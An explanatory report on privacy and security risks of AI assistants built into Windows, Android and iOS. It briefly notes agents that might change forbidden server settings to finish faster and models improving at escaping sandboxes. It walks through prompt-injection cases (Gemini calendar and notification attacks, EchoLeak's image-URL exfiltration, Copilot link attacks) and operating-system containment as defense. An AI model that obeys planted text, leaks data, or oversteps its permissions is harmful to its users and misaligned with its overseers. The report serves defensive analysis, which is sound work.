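Signal, the encrypted messaging app, stopped relying on Microsoft's filters a month after Recall's 2025 release. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025) explains that the Windows 11 app now blocks all screenshots by default. It uses a copyright flag, the same setting that makes a film turn black when someone tries to capture it. According to Microsoft's documentation, content with this flag won't appear in Recall.

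The flag also stops people from taking screenshots they want, and it can break screen readers and magnifiers for people with poor sight. Signal therefore lets users turn the block off, after a warning. According to jlund, Microsoft gave app developers no finer control, although Recall already leaves out private browsing windows by default and could have treated private messengers the same way.

Brave, which makes a privacy-focused web browser, found another workaround in July 2025. Its browser labels every tab as private, so Recall leaves the tabs out of its snapshots. Peter Snyder, Brave's principal privacy researcher, told The Register that Recall isn't designed to let other software control what goes into the snapshots.

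Microsoft could reply that Recall's users turned it on themselves, can exclude any app they like, and may well want to search their own chats. An app that blocks Recall overrides that wish. But the other person in the chat made no such choice, and people use Signal partly because they can set messages to disappear. Recall could still have a snapshot of a message that both people believe is gone.

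Because each app has to handle its own protection, a message may be safe from Recall in Signal but exposed in an email program whose developer never thought about it. The protection also works only as long as Microsoft keeps honoring the flag. jlund wrote that Signal would stop supporting a platform that was no longer suitable for private apps. That is a real threat, but carrying it out would leave Signal's Windows users worse off.

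### Running the model on the device

Recall uses local AI models to process its snapshots, and phones increasingly use such models to summarize messages or suggest replies. On Android, an app passes its text to AICore, a system service that runs Google's Gemini Nano model and returns the answer. According to Google's documentation, AICore keeps requests separate, has no direct connection to the internet, and stores neither the text nor the answer afterwards.

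If that is accurate, a good deal of risk disappears. Nobody can intercept the text on its way to a server, Google's staff can't read it, and Google has no copy that a court could order it to hand over.

Local processing protects little beyond the model's own handling of the data. The app that asked for a summary can still send that summary to its own servers. Malware on the phone, or a person holding it unlocked, can see whatever the owner can. jlund adds that a local model with enough permissions could scan someone's files to build an advertising profile. It would only have to send out the profile, while every document stayed on the device.

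### Private Cloud Compute

Apple sends harder requests to its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) servers, which it designed so that even its own staff can't read the data being processed. According to Apple's 2024 description, the phone does most of the checking before it sends anything.

Before sending a request, the phone obtains signed evidence of exactly which software the available servers are running. It checks this against a public log, which Apple can add to but can't secretly edit, and sends the request only if the software is listed there. The phone encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it, and sends it through another company's relay to hide the phone's internet address. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. Apple left out the remote login that engineers would normally use to look inside a running server.

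Apple also publishes the server software for outside inspection. Researchers can run a copy on a Mac, and Apple has offered up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. This is stronger than an ordinary privacy policy, under which a company can break its promise to delete data without anyone noticing. To break that promise with PCC, Apple would have to put the altered software in a public log or defeat its own hardware checks.

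PCC protects well against a curious employee, a hacker who breaks into a server after the request has finished, and a demand for old conversations. Its guarantees still depend partly on Apple, which makes the servers and their security chips and writes the iPhone software that performs the check. Publishing code lets researchers look for flaws but doesn't ensure that they find them. Most owners will never check anything themselves, though they can export a report of the requests their phone has sent to PCC.

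PCC also doesn't control how much data the phone puts into a request. If Siri included a whole email thread when it needed only a flight number, the server would process the whole thread just as securely. PCC's promise of deletion doesn't cover the answer once it is back on the phone.

Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs larger Gemini models in sealed-off parts of Google's data centers, and its first uses were a few features on Pixel 10 phones. The security firm NCC Group reviewed it and found, among other things, a timing weakness in the relay that might help identify a user under certain conditions. Google considered the risk low. Ordinary chats in the Gemini app don't get this protection.

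### Six ways for privacy to fail

On-device models and sealed servers both limit who can read the data while a model is working on it. Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, argue that this leaves most of the privacy problem unsolved. Both work at Google, which has an obvious stake in the subject. They list six ways in which an assistant can invade someone's privacy without sending anything off the device:

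- Access expansion: data that used to sit in separate apps becomes available to one assistant.
- Context collapse: the assistant mixes parts of life that the person keeps apart, such as work and health.
- Inference amplification: it combines dull facts into a sensitive one.
- Persistence: prompts, summaries and indexes outlive the task, and someone finds or reuses them later.
- Actionable disclosure: the assistant brings up something private at the wrong moment or tells the wrong person.
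- Governance drift: an update or a policy change alters what the assistant can do, and the user has no good way to inspect or contest it.

Their main example is an assistant that prepares someone for a meeting. It reads the calendar entry, some recent emails and a draft document, all on the device, and then offers to write a follow-up message. Each source might look harmless to a colleague. The calendar entry gives a time and a room, the emails are a bit stiff, and the draft is about changes to a team. But the assistant could conclude from all three that its user is negotiating a sensitive personnel issue.

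None of the three sources contains that conclusion, so per-app permissions can't really protect it. A user who let the assistant read the calendar was thinking about appointments. The conclusion may also be wrong, which could be worse for the people involved than a correct one.

The assistant may then save the conclusion as a "memory". Weeks later, that memory could shape an unrelated suggestion or appear when somebody else is looking at the screen. If the assistant drafts the follow-up email, it might include a detail from the confidential document, and a tired user might send it. Chung and Badhe think a simple "Send this?" is not enough. The confirmation should show which private sources the message draws on, and the system should block details that don't belong in it.

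After someone deletes the emails, the summary and index entries made from them can remain. The index entries are lists of numbers, called vectors, but they can reveal much of the original text. In a 2023 experiment that Chung and Badhe cite, Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of short passages word for word from their vectors. A proper delete button would also have to remove everything the system had derived from the emails.

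### How the components scored

Chung and Badhe also rated four components on five dimensions, using a scale from 0 to 3. A component gets 1 for a general setting or a policy statement, 2 for a control that works and is visible for that particular feature, and 3 for an enforced control backed by logs and tests. The first version of their paper gave these scores:

| Component | Limits on data access | Limits on mixing and inference | Memory and retention | Tool use and remote routing | User control and accountability |
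|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device models, as offered to apps | 2 | 1 | Undocumented | Not applicable | 1 |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Google's AICore with Gemini Nano | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Microsoft's Recall | 1 | 1 | 2 | Not applicable | 2 |

A later revision is more cautious about the fourth dimension, which is whether people are told when the AI uses a tool or sends their request to a server. It leaves every component undetermined on this dimension. This is probably the most important of the five ratings for someone trying to work out where their email went.

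Chung and Badhe based the scores on public documents and tested no devices, so a company with candid documentation could outscore one with better engineering. The rows aren't a ranking, because each covers a different kind of feature. For example, Recall has no score for tool use because it takes no actions, and AICore's row leaves out what an app does with the answer it receives.

Google's component didn't score highest, so the scores don't obviously favor the authors' employer. The choice of components is a bigger limitation, because none of them is a complete assistant like Gemini, Siri AI or Copilot. The assistant in the meeting example gathers context and acts on it, but the ratings mostly cover the underlying components.

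The second column is still informative because all four components scored 1 for keeping contexts apart and avoiding unnecessary inferences. The companies have documented in detail where their models run and how they encrypt data, but they give much less evidence that anything would stop a local model from inferring that its user is ill or about to fire someone.

### Perplexity on the Galaxy S26

Samsung has given Perplexity, an AI search company, some of the access that platform owners mostly keep for their own AI. In February 2026, Samsung announced that its Android-based Galaxy S26 would include an assistant from Perplexity. Owners can open the assistant by saying "Hey Plex" or holding the side button, and it works with Samsung's Notes, Calendar, Gallery, Reminder and Clock apps, plus some apps from other developers.

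Perplexity promoted this as operating-system-level access, which it said only Google had previously had on a Samsung phone. Samsung said it did this because people already use several AI services, and building them into the system saves switching between apps and repeating commands.

The objection is that having to switch between apps helps keep their data separate, and an assistant with access to several apps gets around their sandboxes. Signal's jlund warned in 2025 that AI agents with pervasive permissions could break the "blood-brain barrier" between apps and the operating system. With Perplexity, the data may also go to another company with its own servers and retention rules.

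"System-level" is vague and can make the access sound broader than it is. Samsung's list of apps suggests that the assistant gets data through defined channels rather than by watching the screen. The privacy risk depends on which data leave the phone and how long Perplexity keeps them, and an owner can't judge either from the fact that the side button opens the assistant.

### People at special risk

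Most privacy designs for AI assume that the attacker is remote, such as a hacker or the company itself. An abusive partner who lives with the user may know the PIN. Encryption then gives little protection, because signing in correctly decrypts everything. Brave's Snyder gave The Register the example of a partner who looks through Recall and finds visits to websites offering support, medical help or a way to leave.

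Abusers read their partners' phones long before AI, but searching by meaning makes it quicker. With five minutes and an unlocked phone, an abuser might once have scrolled through a few conversations, but with an assistant that can search everything, they could ask whether their partner has been looking at apartments.

Chung and Badhe recommend private modes, an emergency pause, and a way to delete records without revealing the deletion. The last matters because a missing afternoon in Recall's timeline could make an abuser suspicious. An opt-in rule protects abuse victims less than it protects most users, since the abuser may have set up the computer.

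Keeping data on the device is not very reassuring on a work computer, where the employer owns the device and decides much of what the system does. Microsoft set a useful limit in 2024, when it said that an administrator could stop Recall from saving snapshots but could not turn it on for a worker. But a worwho turns Recall on for convenience may create a detailed record of the working day. Chung and Badhe warn that export settings, administrator logs and the software companies use to prevent leaks could turn such a record into workplace surveillance.

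Snapshots may also put employers' data at risk, since an employee could keep it without copying any files. Arntz reported Hagenah's 2024 warning that people who use their own laptops for work could leave their jobs with huge amounts of company data in their snapshots.

Journalists gain more than most people from local processing, because a technology company can't give the police a conversation it never received. But police who seize the laptop may find everything in one place, already indexed, and in some countries they can force the owner to unlock it. Lawyers, doctors and activists have much the same problem, and for all these groups a short retention period or no record at all is safer than good encryption.

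A source who leaks a document has even less control than the journalist. They can use Signal, set the messages to disappear and keep every AI feature off their own devices, but they can't tell whether the journalist has turned off Signal's screenshot block to use a screen reader, or has left Recall running.

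## Can a message or web page take control of the assistant?

If someone uses an AI assistant, an attacker might be able to see their inbox just by sending them a message. Security researchers have made this work against Gemini and Microsoft's workplace Copilot and, in a more limited way, against the AI model on iPhones. The companies have fixed the attacks described here, but the underlying weakness comes from how language models read text, so the fixes make attacks harder without ruling them out.

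### One stream of text

A language model receives all its input as one sequence of text. When someone asks about a flight, the software combines the company's standing instructions, the user's request and any retrieved text, such as the airline's email. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) describes the same arrangement in Apple's assistant. Prompt injection works because the model learned in training to follow instructions in ordinary language, and a stranger's email can contain such instructions.

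Databases once had a similar problem, but it now has a good solution. Database commands follow a fixed grammar, so a program can pass a customer's name in a slot where it will never run as a command. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) argues that this kind of safeguard can't reliably stop prompt injection, because ordinary language has no such grammar.

Developers can label outside text and train the model to ignore commands in it. This helps, but the labels are more text in the same sequence. Training makes the model tend to respect them, and an attacker can look for wording that overcomes that tendency. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four agents that people install on their own machines and found that all four mixed trusted and untrusted data in this way. None is a built-in assistant, but they rely on the same kind of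 model.

Even an assistant that could detect commands perfectly would still have to work out whether this user would want this sender's request carried out. "Please send me the slides by noon" is a command, and the user may well want the assistant to act on it. Human secretaries sometimes get this judgment wrong too.

### Why the danger needs three things together

An assistant that follows a stranger's instructions becomes dangerous when it reads untrusted text, has access to private data and can send information out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Without that combination, it can be fairly harmless.

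The theft fails if the assistant lacks any one of three things: access to private data, exposure to the attacker's text, or a way to send data out. An assistant that can browse the web and send messages but can't open the owner's mail has few secrets to pass on. If it reads only notes the owner wrote, it never encounters the attacker's text. If it reads mail but can't send anything, it might show the owner a strange answer, but the attacker won't see it.

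The flight request needed all three, and Sullivan notes that Siri AI combines them too. Apple seems to agree about the risk. NowSecure (2026), a mobile security company, reports that Apple used Willison's framework at its June 2026 developer conference, but described the third element as the ability to take actions with external side effects.

Apple's version is broader and probably better, because theft is only one possible harm. An attacker who wants to delete a meeting or unlock a door doesn't need private data. Apple also warned developers about attacks that change the details of a legitimate action. For example, the user asks the assistant to message a friend, and the planted text changes the recipient to the attacker.

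The third element is also harder to remove than it sounds. Loading a picture or opening a web page sends a request to a server, and the requested address can contain data. An assistant without permission to send email may therefore still have several ways to leak the contents of an email.

### Fourteen attacks on Gemini

In the most detailed public test of a phone assistant, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (*Invitation Is All You Need!*, 2025) attacked Gemini on the web, in its phone app and in Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. They put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation, or sometimes in an email or shared document, and sent it to the "victim". When the victim asked an ordinary question, such as what was on the calendar that week, Gemini retrieved the planted title along with the real events.

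Google had taken precautions against this. In Gemini, a central model plans each task and uses separate agents for the calendar, mail, home devices and phone apps. Only the central model can start another agent, and each agent's working text stays private. But an agent has to send its answer to the central model, and the planted text went with it, so text that arrived through the calendar could cause Gemini to switch on the boiler.

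Several of the attacks worked on Android but not on iPhones, where Gemini didn't have permission to open other apps. On Android, the researchers could make Gemini start a Zoom call that showed the victim on camera, or open a web page that revealed roughly where the phone was.

Nassi and colleagues rated the risk of 14 scenarios, then estimated how far a set of defenses would reduce it:

| Initial risk | Scenarios | Estimated risk with defenses |
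|---|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user; opening the windows at home; stealing emails; a worm that spreads by email (not demonstrated) | Medium |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details; phishing (not demonstrated) | Medium |
| High | Reading abuse aloud; switching on the boiler; controlling the lights; locating the user | Low |
| Medium | Spam; deleting calendar events; downloading a file | Very low |
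| Low | Disinformation (not demonstrated in this study) | Very low |

According to the abstract, 73% of the threats are high risk or above, although 10 of 14 is 71%. The researchers demonstrated 11 of the scenarios themselves. The worm and the phishing attack are plausible extensions of those, and the disinformation scenario relies on another researcher's earlier work. "Stealing emails" also overstates the result, since the demonstration leaked the subject line of an email.

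The ratings combine impact with likelihood, which here means how easy an attack is to attempt rather than how often anyone attempts it. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for equipment, expertise, timing, prior knowledge, preparation and what the victim has to do. A typical attack, by the paper's description, scores 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2, which averages 2.5 and just passes the 2.4 needed for "very likely". The researchers recorded the attacks on video but gave no success rates.

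Some of the attacks could also fail for ordinary reasons. Google Calendar lets people block invitations from unknown senders, though Nassi and colleagues reply that most people keep the default setting and that the attacker may be someone they know, such as a boss or a spouse. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis, notes that the planted text does nothing until the user asks about the calendar, and even then may not work.

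The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025, and Google deployed its defenses before they published in August. It made Gemini ask for confirmation before more kinds of sensitive action, tightened its handling of suspicious links, and added classifiers, which are models that try to detect malicious instructions. Google said it had rerun the original attacks and many variations to confirm that the defenses worked. It also called the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed themselves carrying them out.

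The researchers estimated the lower ratings in the last column based on defenses they proposed, not on a second round of attacks on Gemini.

### Getting the user to say yes

SafeBreach, the security company where Yair worked, soon found a way around the confirmations. It reported the new attack to Google in August 2025 and published it on 3 June 2026, according to *Vos notifications WhatsApp peuvent-elles retourner Google Gemini contre vous ?* (Baba Aissa, 2026). The planted text arrived in an ordinary phone notification, for instance from WhatsApp, and Gemini processed the text when summarizing the user's messages aloud.

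IT之家's *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞，黑客利用特殊构造通知信息为AI"下毒"* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an attack that used crafted notifications to make Gemini treat a user's approval of one request as approval of another. One version hid the real request in a language the user couldn't read, and another put it in a part of the message that Gemini doesn't read aloud. If the user said "yes", Gemini could then control devices in the user's home or change a phone number in the contacts list.

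Google mitigated the attack in mid-November 2025 by improving its classifiers. Confirmation prompts are still useful because an attacker must then deceive the user as well as manipulate the model. But they work only if the user sees or hears exactly what they are approving, which is hard to ensure when the user is driving and listening to a summary.

### EchoLeak

The best-known attack on a Microsoft assistant also started with a message. In January 2025 Aim Labs, a security company's research team, found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak, and a public catalog of security flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

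Microsoft 365 Copilot is a cloud-based workplace assistant that can search an employee's mail, files and Teams chats. In the EchoLeak attack, an outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, it retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the instructions, putting sensitive data into the web address of an image. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker.

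Several defenses failed. Microsoft's classifier missed the email because it was worded like a request to a human colleague and never mentioned AI. A filter that should have removed outside links missed the link format the researchers used. Copilot's page could load images only from sites Microsoft had approved, but one of them, a Microsoft service, passed the request on. Copilot also left the email out of the sources for its answer, so the employee would have had little reason to suspect anything.

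Aim Labs called this a "zero-click" attack because the victim didn't have to open the email or click a link, though they did have to ask Copilot something that led it to retrieve the email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) reports that anything in Copilot's context could leak, including the chat history and retrieved files, and that as far as Aim Labs knew, no setting could have prevented it. Aim Labs sells protection against such attacks, so it had a reason to stress the danger, but Microsoft also took the flaw seriously. It rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

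Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its servers in May 2025, and Aim Labs published the details in June. Microsoft said no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a commercial product, not that criminals used it.

EchoLeak is weak evidence about Windows itself or phones, because the filters it defeated belonged to one cloud service and an employer's files are a different target from a family's messages. But the basic design is the same, in that an assistant retrieves a stranger's text and the owner's private data for the same answer. Running the model on the device wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the data escaped when the software displayed the answer.

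### Newer attacks on Copilot

Researchers at the security company Varonis have since published three more attacks on Copilot, each of which required the victim to click a link. The link opened Copilot with the attacker's request already filled in, so Copilot treated it as the user's own, and the attacker didn't need a search to turn up an email they had sent.

The first, Reprompt, affected the consumer version of Copilot. Varonis reported it in August 2025, and Microsoft had patched it by 13 January 2026, according to Windows Central. The second, SearchLeak, affected workplace Copilot and, according to Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), could expose emails, meeting details, private files and one-time sign-in codes. Its link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so ordinary phishing filters were unlikely to catch it, The Next Web noted. Microsoft rated the flaw "critical", although it scored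 only 6.5 on the standard severity scale.

The third, CoSnitch, could take data from services that users had connected to consumer Copilot. Varonis reported it in December 2025 and Microsoft released fixes on 18 August 2026, according to Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)*. None of the three attacked the Windows agents that click and type in other apps. Microsoft warns in *Experimental Agentic Features* that prompt injection could lead such agents to leak data or install malware.

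### How often do attacks work?

The clearest attack success rate for AI built into an operating system comes from a test of Apple's on-device model, which other developers can use in their apps. RSAC, which runs a large annual security conference, reports in *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* that its researchers made the model produce text of their choice in 76 of 100 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 67% to 83%.

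According to 9to5Mac, the researchers randomly picked a task (such as correcting spelling), a harmless Wikipedia paragraph and an offensive sentence for each trial. They then added the attack and checked whether the model produced the offensive sentence. To succeed, the attack had to defeat both the model's training and the filters that Apple seems to apply to the model's input and output. RSAC argues that an attacker could have gone on to reach data in apps that use the model, such as fitness records, but the 76% measures only how often the researchers controlled what the model wrote.

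That rate is also out of date, because RSAC told Apple about the attack in October 2025 and Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. The test also came before Siri AI, which has far more access than the model RSAC attacked. Still, the test points to a possible drawback of local processing, which keeps data on the phone but relies on small models that may be easier to fool. heise online's *Prompt Injection Attacks on Apple Intelligence* notes that the attack took advantage of Apple's use of weaker local models before larger cloud ones.

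An attack with a low success rate can still be dangerous, because attackers can try again. If an attack works 1% of the time and someone sends 100 independent versions, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a filter that catches one version will probably catch similar ones. Even so, a success rate means little unless readers also know how many attempts were made and whether the attacker could adapt to the defenses.

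### Research and real attacks

All the attacks described so far came from researchers. Microsoft said that EchoLeak had affected no customers, and RSAC saw no sign that criminals had used its technique. When the CoSnitch flaw became public, Sri Lanka CERT reported no evidence of active attacks using it.

Attacks that take control of an assistant can be hard to notice. A victim of EchoLeak would have seen a normal answer, perhaps with a broken image. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's research agent, in which the stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the victim's computer could have missed it completely. The assistant's maker may be the only party able to look for victims, and it has some incentive not to find them.

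Criminals may also have had easier options, such as fake login pages and the infostealers that worried Recall's critics. But Pirch and colleagues cite a February 2026 report of hundreds of malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, a popular agent that people install themselves. This suggests that criminals target agents with valuable access, which most new phones now include. It isn't evidence of attacks through messages, because the victims had to install something.

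### One attack, many devices

A default assistant gives attackers a large and fairly uniform target. An attacker can buy the phone their targets use, test a message on it until it works, and then send the message to all of them. Nassi and colleagues describe the extra effort of attacking more people as minimal, since it only involves sending more invitations. RSAC's trigger text could also be reused to deliver different instructions without new computation. RSAC estimated that at least 200 million devices capable of running Apple's model were in use by December 2025, although only 100,000 to 1 million people were using apps exposed to the attack.

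The gap between those two figures is a reason to doubt that one message could take over every phone. People have different settings, apps and habits, and the same model can respond differently to the same text. But a message that worked on only 1% of 10 million phones would still take over 100,000 of them.

A platform owner can also protect everyone at once. Microsoft's customers didn't have to do anything to get the EchoLeak fix, and Google put its defenses in place for all users before the calendar attacks became public. If those users had been spread across 50 assistants from small companies, some would probably have waited much longer. An attack sent widely is also easier to catch, because an email provider that sees a million copies of a strange message can block the rest.

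The reply holds best for attacks the owner already knows about. SafeBreach reported the notification attack in August 2025, and Gemini users remained exposed to it until Google improved its classifiers in November. Microsoft took about eight months to fix CoSnitch. An attacker who found either flaw first and kept quiet would have had longer to use it. Filters can also miss a reworded version of a known attack. NowSecure reports that Apple told developers this in June 2026 and said that only fixed rules, which don't depend on a model's judgment, can guarantee security.

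Central filtering is probably more effective against mass attacks than targeted ones, because a criminal who emails a million people gives the platform owner many chances to notice. The owner has almost no chance of noticing a stalker who writes one message for one person, and the stalker may already be in that person's contacts.

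## How can an operating system limit what the assistant does?

Filters can't reliably stop an assistant from obeying instructions in a stranger's email, but the operating system can limit the damage a fooled assistant does. Banks similarly train tellers to spot fraud and also cap how much a teller can pay out without a second signature. Operating systems have limited ordinary programs in this way since the 1970s, and the platform owners are now deciding how strictly to limit their own assistants.

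### Four old principles

Least privilege means that a program gets only the access its task requires. Pirch and colleagues give the example of a weather add-on, which has no reason to read private email. By the same rule, an assistant that tells someone's sister when a flight lands should get access to only one contact and one booking email, and permission to send one message. In practice it usually has standing access to all the contacts and all the mail, because nobody knows in advance which email it will need.

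Separation of privileges means dividing a system so that the part exposed to untrusted material has little power. In a modern web browser, the process that draws a page can't open the user's files, so a malicious page that takes over that process still has to break out of it to reach them. An assistant could work the same way. One component would read the airline's email and return only a flight number, and another, which never receives the email's text, would send the message. An instruction planted in the email could then reach the second component only if it fit in the space for a flight number. This arrangement is less flexible, since it can't answer questions such as "does the airline say anything odd about my bag?"

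Operating systems also try to check every access, using a component called a reference monitor. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies three conditions that James Anderson set out for such a component in 1972: programs can't get around it, they can't alter it, and it is simple enough for someone to verify. A standing instruction to the assistant, such as "never open files outside this folder", fails all three because the model may ignore it, planted text can override it, and nobody can prove in advance what a neural network will do with it.

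The last principle concerns logs. A program that can alter the log of its own actions can hide them from an investigator, so operating systems restrict who can write to important logs. For an assistant, Li and colleagues also want the log to link each action to the input that caused it. Otherwise the owner could learn that the assistant sent an email but not whether the owner's request or a calendar invitation prompted it.

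### Agent workspace in Windows

Microsoft's agent workspace, the separate session for Windows agents, is an attempt to apply these principles to a consumer assistant, and Microsoft has documented it in unusual detail. The first agent to use it was Copilot Actions, which can organize files, update documents or send emails.

On Windows, each agent has its own account and desktop, so the owner can keep using the PC while the agent works. According to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), the agent gets a standard account, and people can share files with it as they would with a relative who uses the same computer. Windows counts the agent as another user, so someone who tries to shut down the PC while Copilot Actions is busy may see a warning that somebody else is still using it.

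The separate account lets people tell the agent's actions from the owner's, and it keeps the agent out of most of the owner's personal files. The exceptions are six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. The agent can't open the hidden folder where browsers keep saved passwords, which a program running in the owner's own account could. But many people keep tax returns and passport scans in the six folders, and the agent can both read and change files there. It can also use any app installed for all users of the PC.

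Windows Latest (2025) reported in November that, in the earliest preview, turning on one setting gave the assistant read and write access to the owner's personal folders. The owner could remove that access only by turning the whole feature off.

Test versions of Windows from December 2025 have a separate permission for each agent. When an agent requests files in the six folders, Windows asks the owner for consent. A settings page then offers three choices for that agent: always allow access, ask every time, or never allow it. This is clearly better, because the owner can now trust one agent without trusting them all. As Microsoft describes it, though, each choice covers all six folders, so a person who wants help sorting holiday photos has to give the agent access to Documents too.

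The same test versions put connectors inside the workspace by default. A connector is a small program that links an agent to an app or a Windows tool, using a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Windows keeps a registry of connectors and prompts the owner for approval before an agent can run one. Without this step, an agent shut out of a folder might reach the same data through a connector.

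### Aims and controls

Microsoft's stated aims go further than these controls. It wants users to approve every request for their data and every action an agent takes. But "Always allow" removes the need to approve each data request, and Microsoft promised only that Copilot Actions "may" ask for additional approval before sensitive steps. Microsoft also says permissions should expire, but none of the three choices does. Agents must be able to produce logs, and Microsoft plans for Windows to be able to check them against a record that shows any tampering. These gaps are not damning for a preview, since previews exist to find them.

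Windows now includes Sysmon, a tool that records system events in the Windows event log, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 11, version 26H2 for IT pros* (2026). Because agents have their own accounts, an investigator could use these records to see which programs an agent had started. But Sysmon is off by default, and few home users are likely to turn it on.

Microsoft's agent workspace is off by default. The company advises people to understand the security implications before they turn it on, including the risk that text planted by an attacker could make an agent leak data or install malware.

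The workspace reduces that danger but doesn't remove it. A PDF in Downloads might contain a planted instruction to email the newest file in Documents to a stranger. The agent may already have permission to read both folders and send email, so the attacker wouldn't need to break in. The separate account would keep the browser's saved passwords out of reach, and the log might show afterwards what happened. The documented limits cover files, apps and connectors, but not where the agent may send data, which matters most in this kind of attack.

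### Execution containers

In mid-2026, agent workspace was still a preview. That June, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced a broader system, Microsoft Execution Containers, which became generally available in October. A developer or administrator lists the files and network destinations an agent may use, and Windows enforces the list while the agent runs.

*Microsoft Execution Containers*, the company's October announcement, states that "an agent cannot be its own security authority" and illustrates this with an agent that updates a website. The agent needs to edit the site's files and may need to read the live server's settings, but it should not change those settings. It might try to change them anyway if that were the quickest way to finish, and this would break the site. A boundary blocks the change even when the model attempts it.

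Limiting network destinations addresses the gap in the PDF example, since an agent that can contact only an airline's website can't easily send a file to a stranger. But somebody has to list the allowed destinations, and while a company has an IT department for this, a household depends on whatever the agent's developer chose. The list is also hard to write for a general assistant, because its owner may ask about an airline today and a plumber tomorrow.

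The name covers several levels of isolation. The lightest confines a single process, which suits code that a model has just written. A stronger form gives the agent a separate session and account, much like agent workspace. In June, however, Microsoft planned to support only sessions without an interactive desktop at first, which rules out agents that work by clicking through apps. Small virtual machines, which would be harder to escape, were still planned for later. Microsoft justified them by citing research showing that language models are getting better at breaking out of sandboxes.

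Some agents won't have a separate session. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a coding setup in which the agent runs in the user's own session and only its tool calls and code run in containers. That may be a sensible trade-off for a programmer, but a buyer can't learn much from the phrase "contained by Windows" without knowing which kind of containment it means.

Companies are releasing consumer products before all of this is finished. Giret (2026) reported in September, in *Microsoft Introduces Unified Copilot Desktop App With Code and Autopilot Features*, that the merged Copilot desktop app already included agentic AI. In October, Microsoft was still promising that Windows would "soon" use its account system to distinguish an agent's activity from a person's.

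### Android's two routes and Apple's restraint

Android gives an assistant two ways to act in apps, and App Functions limits it much more than Computer Control does. Through App Functions, the assistant can do only what an app's developer has chosen to offer, so it may be able to send a message but not delete a conversation or change the account's password. Computer Control lets it press any button the app displays, including ones the developer never expected software to press.

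Google also restricts screen automation to a separate virtual window, which keeps the assistant away from whatever else is on the phone's screen. When Google announced the feature for Gemini in February 2026, it started with a few apps for things like food delivery and rides. The company said users could watch the assistant work and take over at any point, and that Gemini would alert them before a sensitive step such as a purchase. The window is a firmer safeguard than the alerts because Android enforces it whatever the model does. An alert depends on a step being recognized as sensitive, and if the model makes that judgment, planted text might influence it.

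Apple's equivalent of App Functions, App Intents, lets developers require the owner to unlock the phone or confirm the action before it runs. Apple has also held back assistants that pursue a goal by themselves for days. According to AppleInsider's *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* (2026), chief executive John Ternus said in early November that Apple wants to offer agentic tools in Siri, but not until it is sure users truly understand the risks.

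Making an assistant wait for the user after each request does make people safer for now, because it has fewer chances to come across planted text while nobody is watching. Whether the operating system can contain an assistant that someone has fooled would be a better test for when to lift this limit than whether users understand the risk. An office worker who understood prompt injection perfectly would still have lost data to EchoLeak, because the attack gave the victim nothing to notice.

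The restraint may also be short-lived. Less than a week after AppleInsider's article, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported that Ternus had been pressing Apple's software leaders for a more ambitious AI strategy. According to the summary of his report in MacDailyNews' *Apple explores agentic AI for Siri so it can finish tasks* (2026), Siri might begin taking on ongoing tasks, such as chasing a refund, as early as 2027. Apple has confirmed neither the features nor the date. Both accounts could be true, since a company can privately build something it isn't yet willing to release.

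### What two studies found missing

Outside researchers have little access to the internals of Gemini or Siri, so the best tests of containment use agents that people install themselves. Pirch and colleagues attacked four such agents, all of which can use the owner's files, messages and accounts. OpenClaw is the popular original, IronClaw is a version built for security, Nanobot is designed to have as little code as possible, and NemoClaw runs OpenClaw in a sandbox.

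The researchers ran each agent in a virtual machine, which they reset before every test, and monitored what it actually did from the operating system's core. They tried 16 attacks, some through malicious add-ons and some through ordinary messages, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

| Agent | Attacks that worked | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
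|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | 7 | 8 | 1 |

Two attacks worked on all four agents. Someone who could message the agent could extract another person's conversations, and an attacker could make the agent send messages to people it had no reason to contact. An attacker could also alter the log on three of them. Thorough sandboxing helped a lot. For example, the attack that stole saved credentials worked only on OpenClaw, which doesn't use a sandbox by default. Small oversights still let attackers change IronClaw's configuration and extract NemoClaw's standing instructions.

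The totals aren't a fair comparison of the products. Four attacks failed on IronClaw because it lacked the feature they targeted, and Pirch and colleagues turned on a sandbox for Nanobot that is normally off. But when they repeated the tests on IronClaw with two other AI models, most of the attacks still worked, so a better model wouldn't have helped much.

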